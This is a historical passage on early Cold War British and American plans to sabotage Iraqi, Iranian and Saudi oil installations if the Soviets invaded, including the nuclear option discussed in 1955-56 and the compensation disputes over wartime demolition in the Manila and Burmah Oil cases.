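The Royal Engineers trained special demolition parties for Kirkuk, Khanaqin, Alwand and the two pumping stations. According to the Foreign Office statement attached to the State Department report, officers had already scouted the sites. The parties would travel by road and air from Habbaniya, the Royal Air Force base west of Baghdad, and from Basra if necessary. After the trials in Egypt, they planned to bring the army's ordinary explosives, so the British did not have to hide special charges in the oil fields for years, as the CIA did at Aramco.

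The Iraq Petroleum Company and Anglo-Iranian, which had a subsidiary near Khanaqin, would supply volunteers. The army would give them temporary commissions and evacuate them with the rearguard. The commissions would put the oilmen under military orders, which was not possible with the civilian volunteers in the Gulf sheikhdoms. They would also offer the men the same protection on capture that Aramco had wanted for its own staff.

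It is not entirely clear whether troops or oil company employees would have done most of the work. *The Top-Secret Cold War Plan* (Everly, 2016) describes airborne troops who would protect and assist hundreds of employees. The Foreign Office instead described military engineers in charge, with employee volunteers assisting them. The two versions may come from different stages of the planning. The Foreign Office's version was more reliable, because soldiers with standard explosives could have done a good deal of damage even if few volunteers turned up.

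Viable Opposition's *Scorched Earth* (2018), a blog post that draws on the British papers, lists the aims of a plan code-named Neckpiece, also known as Smartweed. The British wanted to deny the Soviet army fuel for moving troops through Iran and Iraq to Egypt. They also wanted to stop the Russians from taking machinery and aviation fuel home, and from "ultimately denying the oil fields to the world". The Iraqi plan served the first aim well. It also covered heavy generating equipment, which the Russians might have wanted to ship home. It did almost nothing for the last aim, because the Chiefs of Staff had refused to plan for plugging any wells.

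At the London talks the Americans persuaded the British to look at this again. The two sides agreed that someone should count the drilling rigs in use at any one time, since it might be possible to destroy them. They also suggested asking the Iraq Petroleum Company whether it could prepare to plug wells, as Aramco had, in case a world war began without an immediate attack on Iraq. Little seems to have come of this, as the State Department reported a few months later that Britain still had no plugging plans for Iraq or Iran.

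### Getting past the Iraqis

Kirkuk is about 250 kilometres from Habbaniya in a straight line, and farther by road. A British convoy would have needed at least half a day to get there, then 24 hours to carry out the demolition. A Soviet army advancing 50 kilometres a day would have taken about eight days to arrive from the border, so the greater danger was that the Iraqi authorities would stop the British first.

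The Iraq Petroleum Company reminded the planners that Iraqi guards had prevented demolitions left until the last moment during the Second World War. The Foreign Office gave no date, but this probably happened in the spring of 1941, when a new government in Baghdad fought the British for a month. If so, the precedent was worse than the Foreign Office made it sound, because the Iraqi army also surrounded Habbaniya, where the demolition parties were based. If that had happened again, the parties might not have been able to leave the base.

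The company concluded that operations succeeded when they were carried out early with troops present. But British soldiers could hardly occupy the Kirkuk oil installations early without telling the Iraqi government why they had come. Britain had publicly promised to defend the Middle East, and the Foreign Office thought Arab governments would not help if they learned that British plans assumed the enemy would overrun their countries. The engineers therefore had to wait until a crisis was serious enough to explain their arrival, but arrive before the Iraqis posted guards.

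The Foreign Office called the plans for Iraq "satisfactory" in 1952, but they became less so over the next few years. By the mid-1950s, Everly writes, the Iraqi government controlled the refineries at Baghdad, Basra and Alwand. Alwand was one of the original targets, so British engineers would now have had to blow up a refinery that belonged to a friendly state. Asking the Iraqis to plan the demolition themselves would have confirmed that the secret policy existed. In 1955 Britain also handed Habbaniya over to Iraq and kept only limited rights to use it, which made it harder to launch a surprise operation from there.

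### Sir William Fraser says no

Iran mattered more than Iraq. According to Everly, Anglo-Iranian produced half of the Middle East's oil and more than half of its petrol, diesel and jet fuel. British officials wanted the company to provide hundreds of employees for the demolitions. Its chairman seems to have learned of this only towards the end of 1950, months after the British had begun describing their plans to the Americans, and he withdrew the company from the plan.

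Everly calls Anglo-Iranian's chairman Sir Thomas Fraser, but his name was William, as the company's statement of late 1951 shows. Anglo-Iranian ran the statement as an advertisement in newspapers, and Norouzi (2025) reprints it in *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*.

Fraser feared that Iran would blackmail or expel Anglo-Iranian if the plan came out. A Tehran newspaper printed rumours of such a plan that December, which must have strengthened his fear. He was particularly worried about the American oil companies. R. Kelf-Cohen of the Ministry of Fuel and Power reported that Fraser thought no security measure would work once they were involved, because one of them might leak Anglo-Iranian's part in the scheme in order to take its place in Iran.

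No evidence suggests that an American company meant to do this, but Fraser had some reason to feel exposed, because it was a very bad time to be caught planning to destroy the refinery. According to Cass's *A Splutter of Musketry*, the Iranians knew by early November 1950 that Aramco was to share its profits equally with the Saudi government, and they would accept nothing less from Anglo-Iranian. More Iranians were also demanding nationalization.

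The British government owned 51 per cent of the company, but the ownership agreement kept it out of commercial matters. Fraser argued that denial was a commercial matter because it would be a financial disaster. The argument was shrewd, but it stretched the word "commercial" a long way to cover the company's response to an approaching Soviet army.

### What London kept from Washington

In February 1951, George McGhee, the State Department official in charge of Middle Eastern affairs, lost patience. He called in a British official and told him that the British government had to decide for itself, whatever Anglo-Iranian thought. He considered it "quite unjustifiable" that the arrangements were not complete to the last detail.

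A few weeks later the British offered a plan for Iran that relied entirely on troops, and suggested something similar for Iraq. According to Everly, this stunned the Americans, who believed soldiers would fail without the companies' expertise and manpower.

The offer was misleading because Fraser, under pressure after McGhee's protest, had already grudgingly agreed to let the planners use his employees. The Americans, unaware of this, were urging Britain to obtain the same help. The government had decided to hide Fraser's agreement from them so that US oil companies could not exploit it. D. P. Reilly of the Foreign Office told a senior officer that they were "bound not to let them know" how far the British companies were cooperating.

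Fraser consented on the condition that nobody carry out the plan without his approval until he was sure the company could recover its losses. On paper, the chairman of an oil company could have stopped the British army from disabling the largest refinery in the world at the start of a world war, though ministers would probably have ignored him. The condition would have been awkward to explain in Washington, which may have been another reason for keeping quiet.

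In September 1952 the Foreign Office disclosed to the Americans that the earlier plans had called for British ground forces to work with Anglo-Iranian's staff on selected targets at Abadan and Kermanshah. By then the company had lost its position in Iran and had little left to protect there.

### Losing Abadan

On 7 March 1951 a member of the Fada'iyan-e Islam, a militant religious group, assassinated the Iranian prime minister, Ali Razmara. The Annual Register (1952) notes that he had faced determined opposition, partly because he supported a supplementary agreement with Anglo-Iranian. Parliament voted to nationalize the oil industry later that month. Mohammad Mosaddeq, who became prime minister at the end of April, put the law into effect.

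The last British oil workers left Abadan in early October. *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, a Foreign Office history, calls the enterprise there "the greatest single British investment overseas" and ranks the decision to give it up among the most serious any British government had taken since the war.

The evacuation deprived the denial planners of the people who knew how the refinery worked. The Foreign Office said that demolishing it without their help would be extremely hazardous. It probably meant the danger to the soldiers, who would have been setting explosives among pipes, boilers and tanks without knowing what they contained. In the spring, the Americans had made the same case for using company staff.

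Washington asked whether air strikes in support of British ground troops could save the plan. The British replied that they had no troops to spare. In 1946, when a general strike threatened Anglo-Iranian's staff at Abadan, they had sent an Indian brigade and a cruiser to Basra, just across the border. In 1951 they could no longer call on the Indian army. British officials told the Americans in 1952 that landing engineers at Abadan would take a large land and air operation, and that Kirkuk and Khanaqin would matter more than Abadan to the enemy's campaign.

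The British were probably right to give Iraq priority, even though Abadan was far larger than any facility there. Kirkuk lay close to the route from north-western Iran to the Mediterranean, and its fuel would have been useful to a Soviet army within days. Abadan was at the head of the Gulf, hundreds of kilometres to the south, and was not running. The Soviets would have had to restart it, presumably with Iranian workers, and then move the fuel to the front. Iran's army might also have resisted a landing, and Everly told IranWire that the British worried it would interfere with denial.

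### Bombing a refinery that Britain might want back

The Chiefs of Staff concluded that denial in Iran could "only be carried out by air attack". They gave the task to the commanders-in-chief in the Middle East, but doubted there were enough aircraft to destroy Abadan.

According to Everly, the British settled on a narrower plan. Royal Air Force bombers in Iraq would attack the fuel stocks at Abadan but leave the refinery standing. A British embargo had closed the refinery, so an invader could use only the stocks right away. The bombers would also attack Kermanshah and Naft-i-Shah, including the fuel there. If the enemy got the Abadan refinery working again, the British would bomb a railway.

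Everly says that this railway delivered crude oil to the refinery, but Abadan received its crude by pipeline. The line from nearby Khorramshahr ran inland to join the main railway to Tehran. The planners may have meant to stop refined fuel from travelling north, which would fit the Chiefs' idea of interdiction at Basra.

The British insisted on total destruction in Iraq, but at Abadan they planned to destroy less than the Americans would have at Aramco's refinery. The shortage of aircraft explains most of the difference at Abadan. The British may also have hoped to get the refinery back, although this does not appear in the accounts of the plan.

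Even a limited attack would have endangered the people of Abadan, a city of more than 200,000 at the 1956 census. London had therefore asked Washington to share formal responsibility for the effects, but the State Department declined in April 1952. It replied that "the state of belligerency then prevailing" would govern any denial. This was reasonable if Iran was already at war on either side, but it did little to reassure Britain about the harder case, in which British aircraft would bomb a neutral country's largest industrial city because the Soviet army might reach it.

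The air plan also depended on Iraq, because the bombers would have flown from bases there. The Iraqi government might not have wanted its territory used to attack a neighbour. Even with its consent, British aircraft would have had to strike before the Soviet advance threatened the airfields.

### Why nuclear weapons came up

In August 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup that removed Mosaddeq. The next year a consortium of Western companies took over most of Iran's oil industry, with Anglo-Iranian, renamed British Petroleum, as the largest member. Western staff returned to Abadan, and ground demolition might have seemed possible again.

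British planners saw several obstacles. The Iranian government had kept or was building some facilities outside the consortium, and Britain could not ask it to help destroy them. Viable Opposition describes minutes of 13 December 1955 that mention an "increasing number of local workers in responsible positions" in the region's oil companies. These workers were unlikely to cooperate. An air attack could avoid both problems, but conventional bombers had struggled against German refineries, and Britain was short of aircraft.

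A report that the Chiefs of Staff endorsed in 1955 found that the "most complete method of destroying oil installations would be by nuclear bombardment". This is hard to dispute on technical grounds, since one atomic bomb would have wrecked a refinery that dozens of conventional raids might have left partly working. But the statement is only a ranking of methods by how much they would destroy, not a judgment that complete destruction was worthwhile or a recommendation to carry it out.

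The December minutes also discuss using nuclear weapons against troops, roads and railways. The planners hoped that the growing Allied nuclear force could hold the Soviet army at the Zagros Mountains in western Iran and attack its supply lines. Destroying the oil would be necessary only if that defence failed.

This was a large change from 1947, when the planners had expected to defend a line in Syria and Palestine that left out every oil field. Abadan and Kirkuk both lie behind the Zagros, so the West would keep them if the new line held. The plan made nuclear weapons available for denial, but if nuclear strikes in the mountain passes could stop the Red Army, it also made denial less likely to be needed. The Red Army might have tried to go round the passes, or replied with nuclear weapons of its own.

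### The request to the Americans

In 1955 Britain had only just begun to stockpile atomic bombs, and the first of its new nuclear-capable bombers were entering service. It had more important uses for its few bombs than destroying Iranian refineries, so the Chiefs of Staff turned to the much larger American arsenal.

Everly found that ministers had allowed the Chiefs to ask the United States to use some of its nuclear weapons in Iran if denial became necessary. The two sides discussed the request in London in early 1956. The 1955 finding also covered oil installations in Iraq, but as Everly describes it, the request was only about Iran.

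The records of the meeting include no American reaction. The officials put off a decision until the CIA's George Prussing could inspect the Iranian oil fields and review the British plans. A British memorandum written after the meeting concluded that, in the near future, "American nuclear action" would be the only feasible means of denial in Iran.

Prussing disagreed, concluding after his visit that ground demolition could still work. When a Foreign Office official reported what was probably the same finding to the Chiefs of Staff Committee, someone at the meeting added that many Americans now worked in Iran and American influence there was strong. This made it "increasingly likely" that the two governments could achieve denial on the ground "as opposed to destruction by nuclear bombing".

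The month on the Committee's minutes is illegible, but the meeting was probably in spring 1956. The Committee was discussing a paper by the Joint Planning Staff, and the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive lists a paper by that staff on oil denial in a file covering 15 March to 29 May 1956. If the date is right, within a few months the British went from thinking nuclear weapons were the only feasible method to preferring ground demolition.

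They were only "increasingly likely", not certain, and the Committee wanted a British officer to accompany the American representative on a further tour of oil fields in Iran, the Levant and the Gulf sheikhdoms. Prussing also had a stake in the finding, since he had spent five years promoting ground demolition. But he knew more about it than anyone on the Committee, and his finding did not depend on Iranian workers' goodwill if enough Western staff were available.

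### Studied, requested, never approved

The Chiefs of Staff endorsed the 1955 report, and ministers allowed them to raise the matter with the Americans, but neither approval authorized an attack. No known document shows that the United States agreed, that either government assigned a nuclear weapon to an oil installation, or that anyone received authority to use one for this purpose. The meeting records contain no American reply, but this does not prove that the United States refused. After interviewing Everly, IranWire reported that the question was never decided and that American approval seemed unlikely.

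Some of the publicity in 2016 went further than this. The National Security Archive announced that British "plans envisioned" nuclear weapons as an option in Iran and Iraq, which is defensible only if a plan can mean a paper comparing methods rather than an operation ready to carry out. Unredacted's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016) is right to use "considered", but "oil fields" is doubtful because the 1955 finding concerned oil installations. The bomb would have been aimed at places such as refineries, and the wells were far inland from the refinery at Abadan.

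Malcolm Byrne of the Archive told IranWire that the British military was "very serious about this idea", and the approach to ministers supports that. He also said that nuclear yields were much lower then than they are now. That fits Britain's first atomic bombs, but the British were asking for American weapons, and the United States had tested a 15-megaton bomb in 1954. The British papers that Everly describes do not specify a yield. Even a small weapon would have devastated the city around the refinery.

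Loss of life appears strikingly little in the accounts of the nuclear discussion, although in 1952 the prospect of civilian deaths from conventional bombs had led London to seek a formal American commitment. The planners of 1956 may have taken mass casualties for granted in a general war. Abrahamian wondered what the shah would have thought if he had known. Iran had joined the Baghdad Pact, a defence alliance with Britain, in late 1955, only months before the British asked the Americans about using nuclear weapons on Iranian territory.

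In 1957 the National Security Council adopted a policy that left Iran and Iraq to Britain but allowed only direct military action to keep oil from the Soviets. The CIA then gave up its partnership with the oil companies, so Britain probably lost much of the American help that had made ground demolition in Iran look workable again.

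## Why the oil companies pulled back: concessions, liability and compensation

The oil companies began to back away from denial five years before the CIA gave up its partnership with them. Anglo-Iranian's chairman had objected in 1950 that a leak might get his company expelled from Iran. Aramco, which had prepared more thoroughly than any other company, came to much the same view in 1952 and stopped work on its surface plans.

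### What a leak could cost

Aramco pumped about 390,000 barrels of oil a day in 1948 and about 825,000 in 1952. Everly links this growth to the company's pullback, since Aramco had more to lose by angering the Saudi government as it earned more from Saudi oil. Its concession also had about forty years left. Aramco had shared its profits equally with the government since the end of 1950, but the two sides still quarrelled over revenue (American Historical Association, 2019).

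A leak of the demolition plan was a greater danger to Aramco than the demolition itself. The demolition would happen only in a world war, with a Soviet army close by, when the company would lose the use of its refinery anyway. If its staff disabled the refinery selectively, Aramco might get it back in better condition than if the Soviets wrecked it or the Allies bombed it. A leak could happen at any time in peacetime, and the company would suffer most of the consequences.

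A leak of the plan could have been expensive for Aramco even if the company kept its concession. In the summer of 1953, according to the National Security Council progress report, Aramco was in "very delicate negotiations" over Saudi demands for more money from its own concession and from the pipeline company's. If Saudi negotiators had learned about the explosives in Aramco's stores, they could have asked for a great deal. The companies had also seen from Iran's nationalization in 1951 that a host government could take over an entire oil industry and keep it, at least for a time.

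Growing output cannot be the whole explanation. Kuwait's production rose much faster than Saudi Arabia's, from about 127,000 barrels a day in 1948 to about 750,000 in 1952, yet a month after Aramco had stopped, Kuwait Oil was promising to finish its plans. British protection probably explains much of the difference, because Britain could put pressure on the sheikh if he threatened the concession, whereas no outside power had that kind of leverage over the Saudi king. Kuwait Oil also had no American explosives on its property yet.

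### Aramco stops work

Aramco's doubts became clear in January and February 1952, when a mission of American officials and oil industry representatives toured the fields. The State Department recorded that Aramco, Kuwait Oil and Bahrain Petroleum had not made a final decision about their part in carrying out the plans. Aramco and Kuwait Oil added that they could not agree to destroy their property unless the host governments consented first. They wanted Washington to clear the plans with those governments as soon as possible, so that a later leak would not endanger their concessions.

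The request made sense for the companies. A ruler who had agreed to the plan could hardly call it a betrayal later. If he refused, the companies would have a good reason to drop out without turning down their own government.

On 4 March Aramco told the State Department that it did not want to do any more denial planning, apart from well plugging, unless the Saudi government had approved it. Officials replied that they understood the company's worry about its concession and would continue to put secrecy ahead of the denial plans. But they would not tell the Saudis anything for the time being, mainly because they were about to ask Middle Eastern states to help defend the region. Aramco could therefore reduce its risk only by doing less.

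In July the company went further and said it could no longer take part in surface planning anywhere in Saudi Arabia. It asked the government to remove the special explosives and written plans from its property. Its training in explosives had already made it fear a leak, and according to Everly, the growing number of Saudi employees added to that fear. American diplomats in the country agreed that a leak was inevitable.

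Aramco still offered to continue planning with officials in Washington, and a very limited amount of this took place, according to the National Security Council report. In July officials had expected to use the consulate at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, for the plans and to keep up-to-date copies in Washington. By January 1953 the State Department had concluded that the consulate lacked the facilities and security for further planning, and that Washington was too far from the plant and its technicians.

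The explosives stayed in Aramco's stores for years because American officials had nowhere else to put them and thought moving them was riskier than leaving them there. A move would have required trucks, drivers, guards and an explanation for any Saudi official who stopped the convoy. Leaving the explosives in place also kept the demolition plan usable, although the officials did not mention this.

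But Aramco bore more of the risk than the government, because a Saudi inspector who found the explosives would have found them on Aramco's property. Aramco had asked the government to take them away. At the London talks in September 1952, the British asked the Americans to tell them if Aramco raised the matter again.

### Staff the companies could not order to stay

When the National Security Council drafted NSC 26/2, its staff assumed that an oil company could assign the work to its employees. The government would ask the company in Saudi Arabia to agree to have duties assigned to the company's employees and to ensure their cooperation.

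By early 1953 none of the four companies in the area of American responsibility would accept responsibility for carrying out denial. According to the State Department, they believed that their employment contracts gave them no right to order anyone to take part. This seems reasonable, since employees hired to run oil facilities had not agreed to stay behind and destroy them as a Soviet army approached.

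The companies also wanted to avoid giving orders because they thought that forming their own denial organizations would put their concessions at risk. If Aramco ordered its staff to destroy the refinery, it would be destroying what the Saudi king had licensed it to run, whereas it could at least argue that it had not taken part if American citizens did the work at their own government's request.

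The State Department's solution was to ask for individual volunteers when the time came. This met the legal objection but made the plan much less certain, because planners could not know how many people would volunteer until the war had started. By then, many employees would be thinking about how to get themselves and their families out. The companies also wanted troops to protect the volunteers, but Everly notes that the CIA's plans did not include this protection.

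Nobody had settled the volunteers' legal status either. Prussing had told the British in May 1951 that Aramco's employees would receive military commissions. But when the British asked about the constitutional position of American civilians at the London talks more than a year later, the American delegates could only promise to find out. Volunteers might therefore have lacked the military status that Aramco had hoped would protect its staff if the Soviets captured them.

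### The three letters

Bahrain Petroleum and Kuwait Oil wanted something in writing. On 3 April 1952 Kuwait Oil's American representatives asked the State Department for a statement that the company had done its denial work on American instructions, with British agreement. They meant to show it to the Sheikh of Kuwait after a war. The department replied that its files and Britain's already held ample evidence of this, and that if they still wanted a document they should ask the British. Those files were secret, so they would have been little help to the company in trying to save its concession.

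At the London talks that September, the American delegates tentatively suggested three letters.

| Letter | Draft content | Likely use to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Britain, with American approval, requisitions the company's property for destruction | Supports a claim for compensation, and lets the company tell the ruler that it had no choice |
| Instruction to individuals | Britain, with American approval, instructs the company's staff, as individuals, under the senior authority in the area | Separates the company from the demolition |
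| Intent | Both governments will "seek diligently" the ruler's approval | Gives the two governments the task of satisfying the ruler |

The companies cared about the exact wording. Gulf Oil, which owned half of Kuwait Oil, wanted Britain to use the phrase "requisitioned for destruction", following a precedent from the Philippines during the Second World War. Bahrain Petroleum preferred "commandeered". The letter to individuals was also slightly awkward because it would have given instructions to people who were supposed to be volunteers.

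The officials thought that Kuwait, Bahrain and possibly Qatar would need the letters but that Aramco might not, even though Aramco was the company most worried about its concession. They did not explain why, but the likely reason is that Britain's political agreements in the sheikhdoms allowed it to requisition oil property, whereas the United States had no such power in Saudi Arabia. A letter from Washington claiming to requisition a refinery there would have had little legal basis and would probably have offended the Saudi government.

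Everly writes that the State Department refused to provide letters, and that the British rejected the idea because they saw it as "a lever which might be used in any subsequent discussions on compensation". This fits the answer Kuwait Oil received in April, but the minutes of the September talks, which the State Department attached to its report, show that both sides were more open to the letters. According to these minutes, the American government had taken no official view but was sympathetic, and its delegates favoured the letters in principle, although they had not yet consulted the department's lawyers. The British thought that some letters might well be necessary, but wanted to ask their own lawyers and Sir Rupert Hay, the Political Resident in the Gulf. Both delegations recommended that their governments consider the letters, and in March 1953 the State Department still listed sending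 them among its plans.

Despite this sympathy, the officials meant to hand over the letters on requisition and on individual staff only when the order for demolition arrived. One company, and possibly a second, wanted the letter of intent straight away. The delegates thought this might be unwise for security reasons and suggested keeping it in government files. In their final recommendations, they proposed holding back all three letters until the governments ordered denial.

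Letters delivered on those terms might have helped a company after a war, in court or in an argument with a ruler. But the companies mainly feared that their secret would come out in peacetime, when no order had arrived and the governments were still denying everything. The letters would have been no help then, so Everly's account is right that neither government was offering a document the companies could use.

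### The oil terminals in Manila

The companies also wanted to know who would pay for the damage. They told the 1952 mission that they expected Washington to treat their claims for work and losses like claims from similar industries elsewhere. The obvious comparison was with oil terminals the US Army had blown up in Manila in 1941, but American courts were still deciding that compensation case.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the army's chief engineer in the Philippines wrote to the oil companies on 25 December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on Manila. He told them that the army was requisitioning their depots and would handle any destruction. The army commissioned an engineer from one of the companies as a first lieutenant to help. The companies then received letters, issued by command of General Douglas MacArthur,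 directing the destruction of the remaining fuel and the vital parts of the plants. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt for the company's terminal and stocks, and got one, written in pencil. Army personnel finished the demolition at 5:40 p.m. on 31 December, while Japanese troops were entering the city.

After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but it refused to pay for the terminals. Caltex, Standard-Vacuum and Shell sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Court of Claims decided for the companies on 6 November 1951, according to a later order in the case (Counsel Stack, *Caltex (Philippines), Inc*, 1953).

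That judgment still stood during the London talks, which probably explains why Gulf Oil wanted the wording used in Manila. Aramco's four parent companies had an even closer interest because they had money at stake in the case. Standard Oil of California and Texaco owned Caltex, and Standard Oil of New Jersey and Socony-Vacuum owned Standard-Vacuum.

On 8 December 1952, ten weeks after the talks ended, the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson relied mainly on an 1887 opinion about railway bridges that a retreating Northern army had destroyed in the Civil War. The Court had said then that the owner bears such losses. Vinson also compared the demolition to pulling down a few houses to save a town from fire, which the authorities could traditionally do without compensating the owners.

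The companies pointed to older cases in which the government had to pay for equipment that the army had taken. Vinson answered that the army had wanted that equipment for its own use, whereas in Manila it only wanted to keep the terminals from the enemy. He also considered the word "requisition" to be "no more than an order to evacuate the premises".

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented, arguing that the government had used the terminals to help win the war just as surely as if it had requisitioned food or animals, so the public should bear the loss. This seems fairer, but Vinson reasonably replied that the companies would clearly have had no claim if the army had waited and destroyed the terminals after retreating.

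The ruling was bad news for the companies in the Middle East, which had hoped that requisition letters and the presence of an officer would strengthen their claims. The companies in Manila had lost despite having both, as well as a receipt. The Joint Chiefs' idea of calling up a reservist who already worked for Aramco resembled what the army had done in Manila, and it would probably not have helped the company's claim either.

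The last-resort rule weakened the companies' legal position because it delayed demolition until circumstances were very close to those in which the Supreme Court had found no duty to pay. A company might have had a better case if the government had destroyed its refinery by mistake, weeks before any real threat. Vinson said that each case depended on its own facts, so this is far from certain. The government's payments for fuel in Manila gave the companies some hope of being paid for fuel stocks in Saudi Arabia, but they were more worried about the refinery.

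### Burmah Oil wins and Parliament reverses it

British companies had even less reason to expect compensation through the courts. Viscount Dilhorne, a former Lord Chancellor, said in the House of Lords debate on the *War Damage Bill* that lawyers had generally believed the Crown owed nothing for lawful destruction in war. A case over oil installations in Burma overturned this belief in 1964, a year after the last known paper on the denial policy.

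British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon on 7 March 1942, the day before the Japanese arrived. Lord Shepherd, the minister in charge of the bill, described the aftermath in the House of Lords (*HL Deb 25 March 1965 vol 264 cc730-44*, 1965). Britain paid £10 million to its own claimants in Burma as a final settlement, including about £4.6 million to Burmah Oil. In 1961 the company sued in Scotland, where it was registered and the time limit had not run out. It claimed £31 million plus 5 per cent annual interest from 1942. At simple interest, the total would have been almost £67 million by 1965.

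In 1962 the government warned Burmah Oil that it would change the law if the company won its case. The company won by three votes to two on 21 April 1964 in the House of Lords, then also Britain's highest court. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, the majority held that the government had used a prerogative power, which the Crown holds without an act of Parliament, and that it had to pay compensation in this case. They made an exception for damage done in the course of battle.

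The American and British judges therefore reached opposite results in very similar cases, in which an army destroyed an oil company's property just before the enemy arrived. The majority in Washington treated the destruction as a loss of war, while the majority in London thought that it was separate from the fighting and that the public should pay for it.

The company's victory also established only a principle, as Dilhorne pointed out. No court had heard evidence, decided how much the company should receive, or ruled on whether Burma's wartime legislation barred the claim.

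The Labour government introduced its bill in early 1965. Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, said in the House of Commons' *War Damage Bill* debate that it would restore the law as people had generally understood it and settle about 12 pending cases in the same way. Shepherd estimated that the claims could cost the Treasury between £100 million and £160 million. He also argued that it was unfair to pay in full for a factory destroyed to deny it to the enemy when the owner of one destroyed in the fighting had no legal claim. The fairness argument has some force, but it could equally justify giving both owners a legal claim.

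The Lords tried to limit the War Damage Bill to future cases. MacDermot asked the Commons to reject the change (House of Commons, *HC Deb 12 May 1965 vol 712 cc526-609*, 1965), and the final law still applied to past cases. The *War Damage Act 1965* (UK Parliament, 1965), which became law on 2 June, abolished any common-law right to compensation for property lawfully destroyed by the Crown, in Britain or abroad, during a war or "in contemplation of the outbreak" of one. A British owner of a refinery in Kuwait would almost certainly have had no common-law claim to compensation, even if British officials had ordered its destruction too early.

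An agreement made in advance would have been more useful to the oil companies than either lawsuit, and at least one company had one. Shepherd told the House of Lords that the Anglo-Saxon Petroleum Company, part of the Shell group, had destroyed its property at Miri and Seria in Borneo under a contract. The parties had signed the contract before Japan entered the war, because it was already clear that nobody could defend the sites.

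Planners had been just as pessimistic about the Middle Eastern fields since 1948, and they had far more time to arrange contracts. But when the Americans asked about compensation in September 1952, the British delegates said they believed their government would consider it only after a war, in light of the circumstances then.

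## Secrecy, sovereignty and deterrence

No known record shows that any government that had granted an oil concession agreed to the denial plans. American officials knew from the beginning that acting without consent was a legal problem. NSC 26, a National Security Council staff paper of August 1948, stated that the United States had no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy or damage its natural resources without its consent. It also noted that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Iran were sovereign states and members of the United Nations.

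This was the final reason the staff listed for treating destruction as a last resort. They did not conclude that the United States needed consent before acting.

### How far the legal admission went

The admission covered only peacetime, and the planners expected to act during a world war. But Saudi Arabia and Iran would not automatically have been part of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutral countries makes their territory inviolable, so wrecking a refinery in a neutral Iran would also have been hard to justify. If Soviet troops had already crossed the border, the Americans could have argued that they were helping the victim of an attack, though this would have been hard to reconcile with burning the country's fuel without asking its government.

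The staff also applied the rule only to destruction, and thought that preparing for it did not commit the United States to anything. Yet the CIA brought military explosives into Saudi Arabia, and Aramco trained foreign employees to use them, apparently without the Saudi government's knowledge. That probably infringed Saudi sovereignty even if nobody ever set off a charge.

The staff wrote that "justice would require" the United States to consider compensation or requests for economic aid, but they recommended no policy on either. The mention of aid suggests they were thinking of the host governments as well as the companies. Saudi Arabia depended largely on its oil revenue, which would have ended when the refinery and pumps stopped working.

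According to Unredacted, the planners would not have thought they were violating anyone's sovereignty. They believed they were saving the Western world and the weak Gulf states from Soviet domination. That may well have been their motive, but it is a poor defence of the plans, because demolition would not have spared anyone a Soviet occupation and would have left the occupied country without its main income. The historian Douglas Little told Everly and Crumpley that Arab governments might have asked, "Who are you to plug our wells and dynamite our refineries?"

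### The Secretary of State's discretion

Under NSC 26, the Secretary of State was to consult the government concerned and try to get its "prior consent or acquiescence", but only "in his discretion". Acquiescence is much weaker than consent, since a ruler who heard of the plan and kept quiet would have acquiesced. The staff's stated purpose was to minimize unfavourable consequences, so they treated consent more as a way of limiting these than as a legal requirement.

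They made a special rule for Saudi Arabia. They wrote that it was "of the greatest importance" that King Ibn Saud or his government should learn of the programme only if the Secretary decided to tell them. Aramco's executives, the CIA and the consul general at Dhahran therefore had no authority to tell them. The Secretary could also order the demolition without asking the king.

The staff did not explain why they singled out Saudi Arabia. It was probably because the Americans would be acting alone there, whereas Britain dealt with the rulers of the sheikhdoms. The United States also needed the king's goodwill for its airfield at Dhahran, and a careless remark could have endangered both the airfield and the concession.

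### For and against telling the host governments

The legal argument for telling the host governments about the plans was that a government that consented to the destruction of its own oil industry could not claim that a foreign power had violated its sovereignty. Aramco and Kuwait Oil also wanted the governments' clearance, so that they would not lose their concessions if the plans leaked.

Local help might have been worth more than either. During the Second World War, Iraqi guards had stopped British demolition work that was left until late. With a ruler's agreement, guards could have protected the crews instead, and the companies could have trained local employees, stored explosives openly at the pipeline stations and rehearsed the whole operation. In 1953 officials worried about protecting company volunteers from a hostile population, but people would have had less reason to be hostile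 if their own government had approved the work.

But officials feared most that the secret would spread beyond the ruler. In 1952 the State Department told Aramco that there was "no guarantee of security" within the Saudi government, and that Britain strongly supported keeping the plans secret. If the news spread, people across the region would learn that the Western powers expected to lose their countries to the Soviet Union, just as the US and Britain were about to ask states there to help defend the region.

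Everly takes this alliance to be the Baghdad Pact of 1955, but in 1952 the scheme under discussion was still the Middle East Defence Organization, and Saudi Arabia later opposed the Baghdad Pact. The worry could still have been reasonable, because the Saudi royal family was a rival of Iraq's. A Saudi king who knew that Britain planned to blow up the Kirkuk oil facilities could have used the information to embarrass Baghdad for working with the British.

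Telling the king about the plan carried another risk, which the officials do not seem to have written down. If he refused, they would have had to give it up or continue against his express wishes. He might also have asked why the Americans were preparing to wreck his refinery instead of defending it. They had no good answer, because the Joint Chiefs had no troops to offer him.

### Always too early to ask

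The Americans never ruled out telling the Saudis permanently. They put it off at least three times, and gave a different reason each time:

- In about 1949 to 1951, they first wanted to know whether the plan would work.
- In the spring of 1952, they were about to open the talks on regional defence.
- In its report on the position in January 1953, the State Department planned no consultation with any local government until "more serious emergency conditions" developed.

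The last answer had some logic, because a ruler with a Soviet army approaching would have had much more reason to agree than one asked to imagine it. The leak would also have mattered less, since by then everyone could see the danger.

But the officials would have been asking permission when they had the least time to spare. Aramco wanted 48 hours for its surface work, which left time to consult the king if the Soviets came overland, but he could have refused and put guards on the refinery the same afternoon. In Iraq, where the British counted on little more than a day, asking first would have meant all but abandoning the plan.

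The two governments nearly dropped prior consent for the sheikhdoms. They planned to withhold the letter promising to seek a ruler's approval until they ordered the demolition, so the Sheikh of Kuwait might have received the request after the fuel tanks had been set on fire.

### Why plugging seemed easier to explain

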